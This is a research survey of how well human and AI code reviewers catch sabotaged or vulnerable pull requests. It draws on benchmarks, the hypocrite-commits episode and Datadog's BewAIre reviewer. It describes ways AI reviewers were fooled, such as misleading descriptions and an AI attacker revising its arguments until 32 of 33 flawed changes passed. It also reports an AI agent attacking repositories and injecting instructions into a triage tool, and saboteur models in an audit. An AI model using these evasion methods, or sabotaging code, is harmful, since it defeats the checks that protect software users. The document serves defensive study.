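All of this evidence concerns honest mistakes, or flaws that researchers planted to resemble them. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something closer to sabotage by sending flawed patches to Linux maintainers under false names, without asking anyone's permission. Each of these "hypocrite commits", as they called them, fixed a real but minor bug in a way that supplied the last missing condition for a vulnerability. They described three such patches. By their account, whenever a maintainer replied that a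 patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw and offered a correct fix, so that nobody would merge the bad version.

The experiment caused an uproar in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux maintainers, banned contributions from the university. He had received more faulty patches from it and suspected another experiment. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then investigated and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the experiment, and that the review process had worked.

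Wu and Lu withdrew their paper after a leading security conference had accepted it. They wrote that they should have worked with the Linux developers from the start, and that they didn't want a study with flawed methods to serve as a model for others. They did not retract the claim that such patches can get past reviewers.

The researchers' account, in which maintainers approved flawed patches, is hard to reconcile with the board's, in which they stopped every one. Whichever is right, three patches are too few to show how reliably maintainers catch such flaws. Maintainers who miss half of all such patches would still catch all three one time in eight, and would miss all three just as often. Even maintainers who miss 60% would catch all three about 6% of the time. Wu and Lu also had no comparison group of harmless patches from unknown senders, so a rejection might only mean that the maintainers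 were wary of strangers.

Much of the evidence therefore has to come from honest mistakes, and some of it applies well to sabotage. If reviewers overlook a missing check because the relevant code is in another file, they will overlook it whether the author left it out by accident or on purpose. Changes that span many directories should be just as hard to read when their author is malicious.

The detection rates transfer less well to sabotage, because Braz and colleagues deliberately chose well-known flaws that a reviewer could find in the code on the screen. A saboteur would avoid flaws like that, so the 46% and 61% in the 2022 experiment are probably too optimistic. However, the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. A maintainer who has worked on a scanner for years would know better which lines matter.

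Familiarity between a reviewer and an author helps catch ordinary defects, but it may make sabotage harder to catch. In Chromium OS, reviewers caught more defects when they and the author had often reviewed each other's code. Paul and colleagues think the reviewers had learned where the author tended to make mistakes. A saboteur doesn't put flaws in the usual places, and years of good work can persuade a reviewer to look less closely. An honest author usually wants to fix a flaw that a reviewer points out, but a saboteur can argue that it doesn't matter. The OpenSSL and PHP figures suggest that a disagreement is sometimes enough to leave a flaw in place.

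Sabotage can also be easier to spot than a mistake, because the saboteur may behave oddly. In AISI's test, the maintainer targeted by an AI agent faced pressure from several strangers at once. Braz and colleagues gave their participants only code, so their experiments can't measure how much such clues help. They also never suggested to participants that the author might be lying. A reviewer warned of this might check the claims in a change's description as well as the code, but might also start to suspect honest newcomers.

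### More changes for each reviewer

A detection rate from an experiment only applies if somebody reads the change, and at some companies that now happens less often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

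Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The total also tripled, so the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 of every 100 pull requests to about 99 of every 310. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

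The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they say they can't rule out slower or less visible damage. This is some reassurance about ordinary bugs, which users notice and complain about. It is very little evidence about sabotage, since nobody undoes a change they haven't discovered. The company is also an unusually keen user of AI, with no limit on what its developers could spend on coding tools, so its figures are probably more extreme than most.

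Other evidence suggests the pressure is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain it. If so, a project could start by checking which accounts send the most changes and who reads those changes.

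Open-source maintainers also have to deal with low-quality AI-generated pull requests, or "AI slop". In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found 1,786, nearly all from late 2025 onwards, with a peak of 342 in May 2026. These came from only 76 projects, and two of those accounted for about 42% of the total. The search relied on maintainers using words like "slop" in a title or label, so it missed every project that closes such pull requests without using those words.

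Maintainers merged only 0.6% of these pull requests and typically closed the others within about six hours. Slop therefore rarely gets into the code and mostly takes up maintainers' time. Maintainers suspected malice in just three cases, but they gave no reason in 439 and may not have looked closely at some of those. Raskin and colleagues hypothesize that the lack of reasons could be a sign of fatigue.

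A maintainer who closes dozens of poor contributions a month could also learn to judge by appearance. In 117 cases the only reason given was that the work looked AI-generated. That habit gets rid of slop quickly, but it would offer little protection against a saboteur who submitted a tidy change with a clear description and passing tests. Better models may make this problem worse, because careless work will look tidy too. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar concern from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery. They accept that the quality of AI contributions may improve, but point out that a person will still have to assess the extra volume.

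Many reviewers have responded by using AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Interviews for the same study suggest that developers turned to AI partly because the number of pull requests was growing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and near the end of the study period the company began to let AI approve some changes without a person.

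## What AI reviewers catch

A project that lets an AI reviewer approve changes without a person relies on the AI to notice harmful ones. In tests published in 2026, AI reviewers caught anywhere from below 4% to above 99% of harmful changes. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers ran the tests, especially what they told the reviewer and how much code they showed it at once.

### Old flaws put back

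Melo and colleagues built SEVRA-BENCH, published in June 2026, from 150 vulnerabilities that open-source projects had fixed and disclosed. They reversed each fix to restore the original flaw and submitted the result as a pull request. AI models wrote 15 descriptions for each change, giving different false reasons for the same code, for a total of 2,250 pull requests. If a reviewer refuses the code with one description and approves it with another, the cause must be the description or chance. Chance plays some part because each reviewer saw each pull request only once.

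The reviewer's instructions were to review the pull request, with no mention of security. Many teams probably start with a setup like this, and human reviewers did badly under the same condition in experiments by Braz and colleagues. SEVRA-BENCH doesn't include a run with security instructions, so it doesn't measure how much they would help a model.

Two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, first reviewed all 2,250 pull requests. Melo and colleagues discarded those that both models blocked and kept the 1,062 that at least one approved, so the published rates cover only the harder half of the cases. A reviewer that blocks 75% of the retained cases would block about 88% of the full set if it also blocked all the discarded ones. The selection also makes those two models look worse than they are, because each retained case is one that at least one of them had approved.

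Eight models then reviewed the retained cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best, followed by GLM-5. All three blocked roughly 70% or more of the cases, whichever kind of description came with the code. The other five (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast) averaged about 20 percentage points lower. Weaker models blocked fewer than 40% when given the descriptions that misled them most.

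The type of flaw mattered even more for the security reason rate, the share of pull requests that a model refused while explaining the security problem:

| Type of flaw | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Code injection (the program runs an attacker's text as code) | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Out-of-bounds read (the program reads memory it shouldn't) | Under 50% | 50% or more |
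| Use-after-free (the program uses memory it has already released) | 30% | 20% |

The other six models also scored below 50% on out-of-bounds reads. The benchmark's strict scoring is part of the reason the figures for memory flaws are low. These flaws still matter to any scanner written in C or C++, because it has to open files that an attacker may have prepared.

All 150 flaws are public, and the models may have seen the original reports or fixes in training. Melo and colleagues therefore think reviewers could do worse on unpublished flaws.

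### Claims that the code can't confirm

Reviewers often noticed when a pull request's description contradicted its diff, for instance by mentioning new tests that weren't there. They did much worse when the description justified the change with something they couldn't check, like the invented "last week's call" in the scanner example.

The description affected whether GLM-5 approved a flawed change, so its mistakes weren't simply failures to detect the flaw. Melo and colleagues examined the pull requests it approved when they came with the kind of description that misled it most. It had rejected over 80% of the same code changes when they came with other descriptions. In one case it declined a change for "removing critical security features under false pretenses", then approved identical code because it "correctly implements the cleanup".

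Reviewers also accepted claims they could have verified. When the description of a change stated that another part of the program already did the job of a deleted check, several models repeated this in their approval without searching for the other part. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this.

Melo and colleagues recommend that an AI reviewer first list what a pull request claims, then test each claim against the code, the tests and the project's history. Reviewers usually do both steps together. A team could also send any claim the model can't test to a person, who can ask, for example, whether a call mentioned in the pull request took place. Otherwise an unsupported claim counts in the change's favour because nothing contradicts it.

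The models had different weaknesses. With one kind of description, Grok Code Fast blocked 10% of the changes, while DeepSeek V4-Flash blocked 80%. A team that switches to a cheaper model can't assume its old test results still apply.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also far more likely to voice suspicion. In about a quarter of its reviews, it wrote that the pull request looked like a deliberate attempt to deceive. GPT-5.5, which was similarly good at blocking, did so in fewer than 1%. Such a warning could prompt a maintainer to recheck the author's earlier work. But every pull request in the benchmark is harmful, so the test doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would accuse an honest contributor.

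### Two studies that seem to disagree

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and gave them to eight models, with and without comments that falsely called the code safe. Without the comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws and the three open models found 53% to 72%. Adding the comments changed these rates by at most five percentage points, and some rates rose.

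Thornton compared the flaws each model found with and without the comments. Out of 100 flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 found one only without the comments and none only with them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found 12 only without them and 17 only with them. None of the eight models showed a statistically significant difference.

The study ran 9,366 trials, but these cover many kinds of comment and several sets of instructions, and the main comparison uses only about 100 programs per model. Thornton calculates that this is enough to detect a ten-point drop almost every time, but a five-point drop less reliably.

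*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects. In the first experiment, six models looked for vulnerabilities in files from real projects. Of these files, 247 contained a vulnerability, and in the other 250 the project had fixed one. The instructions either were neutral or stated firmly that the code was free of particular kinds of vulnerability. The table gives the share of files each model flagged.

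| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, told safe | Fixed files, neutral | Fixed files, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

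GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while Opus 4.5's fell by only about seven percentage points. However, the high neutral rates mean little, because GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly every file whether or not it contained the known vulnerability, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged vulnerable and fixed files at exactly the same rate. Some alarms on fixed files were correct because the files had other flaws. In a sample of 240 of these alarms, a quarter identified a real problem, and for Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%.

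The researchers also checked by hand whether the alarms on vulnerable files named the actual vulnerability. For Opus 4.5, 54% did under neutral instructions and 61.5% did after it was told the code was safe. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives the proportion of all vulnerabilities that it correctly diagnosed, which was about 52% under neutral instructions and 55% after the false reassurance. For Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding proportions were 41% and 44%. The reassurance therefore seems to have mostly suppressed alarms that didn't name the actual vulnerability in these two models. GPT-4o-mini's performance did collapse, and it correctly named only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities after being told the code was safe.

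Several differences help explain why Thornton saw so little effect. Thornton put the false claims in code comments and explicitly asked the models to find vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the false claim in the reviewer's own instructions. A model has more reason to trust those instructions, and an outside contributor can't write them. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, so the flaw was hard to overlook. The real files had a median length of 707 lines, and the typical fix changed five lines. The two models whose performance collapsed were also small ones from 2024.

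Scoring may also have contributed to the result. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained one of the expected keywords, and didn't measure false alarms. A model that listed as many problems as possible would have scored well.

The second experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues is closer to a real attack, and its results partly agree with Thornton's. They put 33 known vulnerabilities back into private copies of 20 real projects, which used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. When the changes were described plainly, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a bug in the service. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected those changes too. Adding stock reassurances gave the attacker no real advantage and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious.

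But 32 of the 33 changes passed review when another AI model argued for each one in detail and revised its argument after every rejection. An attacker who can run the same reviewer privately can do this before submitting anything, so the project sees only the final version. The reviewers in this experiment could read files but not run code, so they couldn't run an exploit test to settle an argument.

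Some of these changes also got through partly by luck. When the researchers had the approved versions reviewed again, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. A project could stop some of these attacks by running two separate reviews and accepting only changes that pass both, but this would cause more false alarms.

Hiding the persuasive text worked better. With the description hidden, the reviewers rejected 16 of the 32 changes. With the commit messages and code comments hidden as well, they rejected another 12. The reviewers had also approved the remaining four with a plain description, so persuasion wasn't the reason they passed.

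Hiding the text may lead an AI reviewer to object to good changes, because an honest description explains why a change exists. The experiment didn't measure this, since the researchers hid the text only on harmful changes. In Thornton's tests, removing comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, apparently because the comments had helped it understand the code.

A team could therefore run one review that sees only the code and another that also sees the explanation. Thornton tried something similar, reviewing each program with and without its comments and counting any flaw that either review found. This caught 20 of the 57 flaws that a single review had missed, at twice the price. A free alternative is to tell the model to treat all comments as untrusted. With that instruction, misleading comments caused models to miss 4 flaws instead of 14, although with numbers this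 small, chance could explain much of the difference.

### Reviewers that flag nearly everything

Newer models still flag harmless code. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, had 12 models label code as vulnerable or safe, using two prompting strategies. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol missed only 0.9% of the vulnerable code but flagged 92.5% of the safe code. At that rate, a project that receives 500 harmless changes a month would get more than 460 false alarms.

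The other strategy reduced false alarms but made the models miss more vulnerable code. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 58.6% of the safe code and missed 23.1% of the vulnerable code. GPT-5.4 flagged only 10.1% of the safe code but missed a third of the vulnerable code. AWS considers that production use requires rates below 10% on both measures, which no model achieved.

Not every AI reviewer will raise this many false alarms. Asking a model whether a piece of code is vulnerable invites it to find something. Reviewers built to decide whether a particular pull request is safe to merge have done much better on harmless changes, but they can still reject a harmful one for the wrong reason.

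### Blocked for the wrong reason

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a change to an automation platform that let users resume a saved AI session by sending its identifier. The program didn't check that the session belonged to the user's project, so one customer could open another's conversation. CodeRabbit blocked the pull request because of a different problem, in how the program displayed a secret on the user's screen. A developer could have fixed the display problem, resubmitted the change and still exposed every customer's sessions.

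Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, contains 89 pull requests with a known vulnerability and 50 harmless ones. The researchers call the 89 "malicious", but the vulnerabilities come from real projects' code and, as far as anyone knows, began as honest mistakes. Before grading the reviews, the researchers wrote down which vulnerability a reviewer had to name in each case. They compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard, a reviewer they had built themselves and ran here on DeepSeek v4-pro, on 31 of the 89:

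| Source of the vulnerability | Pull requests | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects' past fixes | 19 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Undisclosed flaws found in real projects | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

CodeRabbit's block rate was 77%, but its diagnosis rate was 52%. It named the wrong problem in eight of its 24 blocks, and six of those eight blocks were for real flaws that nobody had disclosed before. A team that measured only the block rate would have preferred CodeRabbit to PRGuard.

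The test doesn't establish that PRGuard is generally better than CodeRabbit. PRGuard's lead comes entirely from the 12 undisclosed flaws, where the comparison favors it because PRGuard itself had discovered those flaws while running on GPT-5.5. On the other 19 pull requests, the two reviewers identified the same number of flaws. CodeRabbit's wrong diagnoses are still a problem.

CodeRabbit had particular trouble with changes whose flaw was a missing check. It blocked 9 of 14 such changes but named the missing check in only 3. No line of code contains the flaw, so the reviewer has to infer that a check is needed, perhaps by noticing that a similar function has one. Human reviewers of Chromium OS had the same weakness.

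CodeRabbit named 16 of 24 flaws when the evidence was in files that the pull request changed, but none of seven when the evidence was in a file that the pull request didn't change. The nine-line change to the hypothetical scanner would belong to the second group. A reviewer might reject it because the thirty-second limit seems arbitrary, and the contributor would then make the limit adjustable.

A model with access to the whole repository may still fail to identify a flaw. Chen and colleagues let OpenAI's Codex agent search freely on three cases whose evidence was in a separate but similar part of the program. It blocked the change in four of six reviews but never named the flaw. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

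PRGuard gathers related code before the model reviews a change, including the functions that call the changed code and similar functions that may contain the missing check. The model then proposes a vulnerability and, in a separate request, checks each step of its explanation against the code. A fixed rule turns the result into a verdict. On 12 changes with missing checks, a version given only the diff blocked one with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. The full system blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek, so about half of the flaws still got through. Chen and colleagues changed several things at once between the two versions, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

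On the 50 harmless pull requests, PRGuard raised five false alarms with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. All 50 were completed security fixes, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary changes. CodeRabbit raised no false alarms, but the researchers tried it on only six.

When the researchers repeated PRGuard's review of 44 pull requests, its verdict also changed in up to a quarter of them. A team comparing two reviewers on a handful of examples could therefore easily pick one that scored better only by chance.

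CodeQL, a conventional tool that searches code for known patterns of error, had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 cases but detected none of the flaws. Thornton, however, got the best results by passing warnings from similar tools to the AI reviewer, which then found 27 of the 57 flaws it had missed. But Thornton had confirmed in advance that such tools could detect every flaw in the test. The method is cheap and worth trying, but it will help less with flaws that depend on what a particular program is supposed to allow.

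### One pull request at a time

An AI reviewer can check each pull request as it arrives, or review everything that will go into a release together. In PRWeaver, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 208 planted attacks, release-wide review did much worse than reviewing each pull request separately, even though it might reveal how several changes work together.

The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in three review tools. Each attack had several parts. The researchers also added 24 real, harmless pull requests from the project's history. The table shows the share of attacks each tool detected.

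| Review tool | Each pull request reviewed singly | Everything reviewed in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 50% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 60% | 22% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 22% |

The same model found roughly three times as many attacks when it reviewed one pull request at a time. Batch reviews had found 56% to 67% of the attacks when the harmless changes were left out, so the amount of other material seems to have been the main problem. A team should therefore review every pull request separately and treat a release-wide review as an extra. Separate reviews also give the model more chances to raise false alarms, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure.

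The reviewer should still be able to look up earlier changes. In a similar test with 16 harmless pull requests, access to the project's history raised detection from 44% to 55% in OpenCodeReview, from 61% to 65% in Claude Code and from 52% to 56% in Copilot. A model apparently does better when it can look up history as needed than when it must read it all at once.

Splitting an attack into several pieces left detection the same or raised it by up to five points compared with submitting the whole attack at once, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to notice something. But detection fell by 10 to 18 points when a pull request combined harmful code with real, unrelated work under one plausible description. Many projects already ask contributors to give each pull request a single purpose, and this drop is a good reason to enforce that rule before the AI review starts.

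Detection depended on both the tool and the model. In the test with 16 harmless changes, Haiku 4.5 found 55% of the attacks when run in one tool and 65% in another. When the whole attack was in one pull request, replacing Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised Claude Code's detection rate from 67% to 79%.

### A reviewer in daily use

Datadog, the monitoring company, has run an AI reviewer called BewAIre on its own pull requests since 2025. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the system in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It reads the diff along with details such as the author and the repository type, classifies the change as benign or malicious, gives its reasons and alerts the security team. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, far too many for that team to read.

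Long diffs made the early version of BewAIre less accurate, much as large batches did in PRWeaver. BewAIre now splits long diffs, preferably between files, and classifies each piece separately. If it classifies any piece as malicious, it flags the whole pull request. Splitting keeps a few harmful lines from getting lost in a huge update, but it could also separate two edits that are dangerous only together.

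Datadog reports that BewAIre was more than 99.3% accurate on a test set of hundreds of pull requests, with a false alarm rate of 0.03%. Accuracy is a poor guide when most of the examples are harmless, since a reviewer that approved everything could score well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed, is more informative, and Datadog reports that it was above 93.5%. To reach that average, BewAIre must have caught at least 87% of the malicious changes, even if it passed every harmless one, so it may have missed about one in eight.

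The false alarm rate of one in 3,300, or about three false alarms a week, is impressive if it holds in daily use. The first prototype's rate was over 10%, or about 1,000 a week. But a few hundred pull requests are too few to establish a rate that low, so the figure presumably draws on more than the test set or is less certain than it looks.

Lamb and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to better instructions and examples, and say switching between the leading models mostly affected the cost. For several months, the security team checked every alert by hand and used the system's mistakes to adjust it. Datadog's own testers also tried to deceive it. This takes much more work than turning on a review product with its default settings, and a small open-source project would struggle to do as much.

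BewAIre also has a narrower job than the reviewers in most of the other tests. Its examples of malicious code include stolen credentials, altered build jobs and subtle expansions of access. A change that steals a password often contains something conspicuous, such as an unfamiliar web address. The nine lines that make a scanner skip slow files contain nothing like that, and Datadog's figures don't show how BewAIre would handle them.

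In February 2026 the system faced a real attack. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, targeted nine repositories belonging to six organisations. On 27 February it sent a pull request to one of Datadog's public projects. The code was meant to exploit a weakness in an automated job that ran as soon as the pull request arrived.

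| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The agent opens the pull request |
| 05:26:42 | The build pipeline runs the agent's command, which fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre alerts the security team |
| 05:44:30 | The agent opens a second pull request |
| 05:44:45 | The build pipeline runs the new command |
| 05:46:45 | The agent adds a harmless change to the repository on a separate branch |
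| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix for the weakness |

BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after the pull request opened, which no human reviewer could reliably do. But the build pipeline had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert. A second attempt eighteen minutes later succeeded even though the security team had received the first alert. Other protections limited the harm. The automated job couldn't change the main code or the published versions, and it had no access to important passwords. If a project's pipeline runs code from strangers before anyone has approved it, even a perfect reviewer may catch an attack too late to stop it.

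About two hours after the first pull request, the same account tried to manipulate another of Datadog's AI tools, which sorts incoming bug reports, by submitting reports that contained instructions for it. The tool recognised and ignored the instructions. Hamsen and colleagues don't treat this as proof of safety. They cite an estimate from Anthropic that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Claude Opus 4.6 about 22% of the time. AI reviewers face the same risk because they constantly read text from strangers.

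Datadog later reported that BewAIre had also identified penetration tests, in which people attack a company's systems with its permission, and activity by researchers seeking rewards for reporting bugs. Both are useful checks on BewAIre because these people were trying to get past the company's defences and hadn't designed their work around a benchmark.

### Models tested and models released since

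| Source | Models or products tested |
|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, GLM-5, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok Code Fast |
| Thornton | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro; also the open models Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3; also the products Claude Code and CodeRabbit |
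| Chen and colleagues | PRGuard with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4-pro; CodeRabbit, whose model is undisclosed; a Codex agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| AWS | Twelve models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Llama 3.3 70B |

Datadog doesn't name the model behind BewAIre. By December 2026, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, all newer than the models named in the table. Stronger models usually caught more in these tests, so a reviewer running on a current model would probably do better than many of the detection rates reported here. A project using a small, cheap model to review thousands of pull requests may still get results like Haiku 4.5's.

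Better models also help attackers write more convincing explanations. In the experiment where 32 of 33 changes got through, the attacker used the same model as the Claude Code reviewer, so upgrading both might not change the success rate much. Todoist's AI reviewer let an attacker's changes through even though it reportedly had access to Astra 6.2.

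## Combining human and AI review and measuring the result

Many teams that use an AI reviewer also keep human reviewers, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on how often both miss the same change.

### When both reviewers miss the same change

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes, a person misses 40%, and the team rejects a change if either of them objects. Out of 100 harmful changes, the AI misses 20. If the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the person misses 40% of those 20, so 8 harmful changes get past both.

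Now suppose the person reads a change less carefully because they can see that the AI approved it. If they miss 90% of the 20 harmful changes the AI let through, 18 get past both. The human review then stops 2 harmful changes instead of 12, although it may take just as long.

Errors can also overlap without any such reassurance, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the 100 changes are easy to judge and half are hard. The AI misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the person misses 10% and 70%, so their overall miss rates are still 20% and 40%. Even if neither sees the other's verdict, 12 or 13 changes get past both, and nearly all of them are hard. Real teams are probably closer to this figure than to 8, since people and AI reviewers are both bad at noticing missing checks and flaws whose evidence is in another file.

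### False alarms when attacks are rare

Refusing a change whenever either reviewer objects catches more attacks, but it also adds one reviewer's false alarms to the other's. Suppose one change in 10,000 is harmful, and a reviewer detects 80% of harmful changes and flags 2% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 changes, that reviewer raises about 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones, so about one alert in 250 is real. Within a few months, a busy maintainer could easily learn to dismiss every alert without reading it, because doing so would be right 99.6% of the time.

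Cutting false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than improving detection does. If a reviewer caught every harmful change but still flagged 2% of harmless ones, about one alert in 200 would be real. If it instead kept the 80% detection rate and cut its false alarm rate to 0.03%, the rate Datadog reports for its own reviewer, about one alert in five would be real.

Nobody knows how common sabotage is, so the rate of one in 10,000 is only an assumption. Vulnerable changes of every kind, including honest mistakes, are more common. They made up one in 650 changes in the ten open-source projects mentioned earlier, and at that rate about one alert in 17 would be real. A team therefore gets more use out of its alerts if it checks for dangerous flaws, deliberate or accidental, than if it checks only for signs of malice.

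### What people do with an AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured how an AI's comments affect the person who reads them. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

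Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found 50%, although that review had already identified 42% on average. If they had also found half of the remaining problems, matching the rate of developers working alone, their total would have been about 71%. Instead, they seem to have missed about 86% of the problems that ChatGPT missed, close to the 90% in the invented example. These estimates are rough because they mix a median with an average and assume that the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder to find than the others.

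Developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly looked where it had already commented. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who worked alone. In one program, three people working alone raised eight problems in places that nobody else in their group had mentioned, while three people with ChatGPT's help raised only three such problems.

The developers with AI help took as long as the others, so laziness doesn't explain this well. Tufano and colleagues think the time went into understanding ChatGPT's comments and checking them against the code. Other evidence suggests that AI comments don't necessarily speed up reviews. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but the pull requests took longer to close on average.

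The experiment is better evidence about where people look than about how much they find. With only 24 reviews in each group, the researchers could not have detected even a halving or doubling of the odds of finding a given problem with ChatGPT's help. Most of the planted problems concerned maintenance, such as duplicated code, and current models are far better than GPT-4. However, a stronger model could make people even less inclined to look elsewhere.

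The developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem, so people seem to be good at recognising a correct warning. They were worse at rejecting trivial warnings. On average, they kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments, many of which two independent developers later judged to be minor.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit. They trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code, and gave its comments to contractors who were reviewing short pieces of code with known bugs. The contractors typically had five years of experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece. With CriticGPT's help, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone and reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than CriticGPT did alone. But these assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.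 Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

In both experiments, the human-AI pair found about as much as the better of its two members. GPT-4 was no better than the developers in the first experiment, so it helped them little, whereas CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did in the second. A project that relies on human reviewers would probably gain from adding a strong AI reviewer, but one that relies on an AI reviewer should expect less from a person who only checks the AI's comments. That person will remove false alarms, which is valuable when real attacks are rare, but may find few of the attacks that the AI missed.

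People also miss flaws when they supervise an AI that writes code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes tasks in which a coding agent's work contained a silent defect. In one, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the participant had to notice that it handled refunds wrongly. Over 71 attempts, participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They sometimes failed to fix a defect even when they had revealing evidence in front of them.

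Human review added much more in a small test by Anthropic, which audited AI models rather than code for sabotage. An AI auditing agent working alone exposed one of three saboteur models. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. The AI helped to choose what the person read, but the person judged the material separately. Three models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but a team could try the same approach in code review by having the AI flag the parts of a change that matter most for safety, without giving a verdict on them.

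### Who should look first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two ways people rely too much on automated advice: following a wrong recommendation, and missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it. The second is the greater danger when an AI reviewer approves a sabotaged change, because an approval, unlike a warning, doesn't give the human reviewer anything specific to check.

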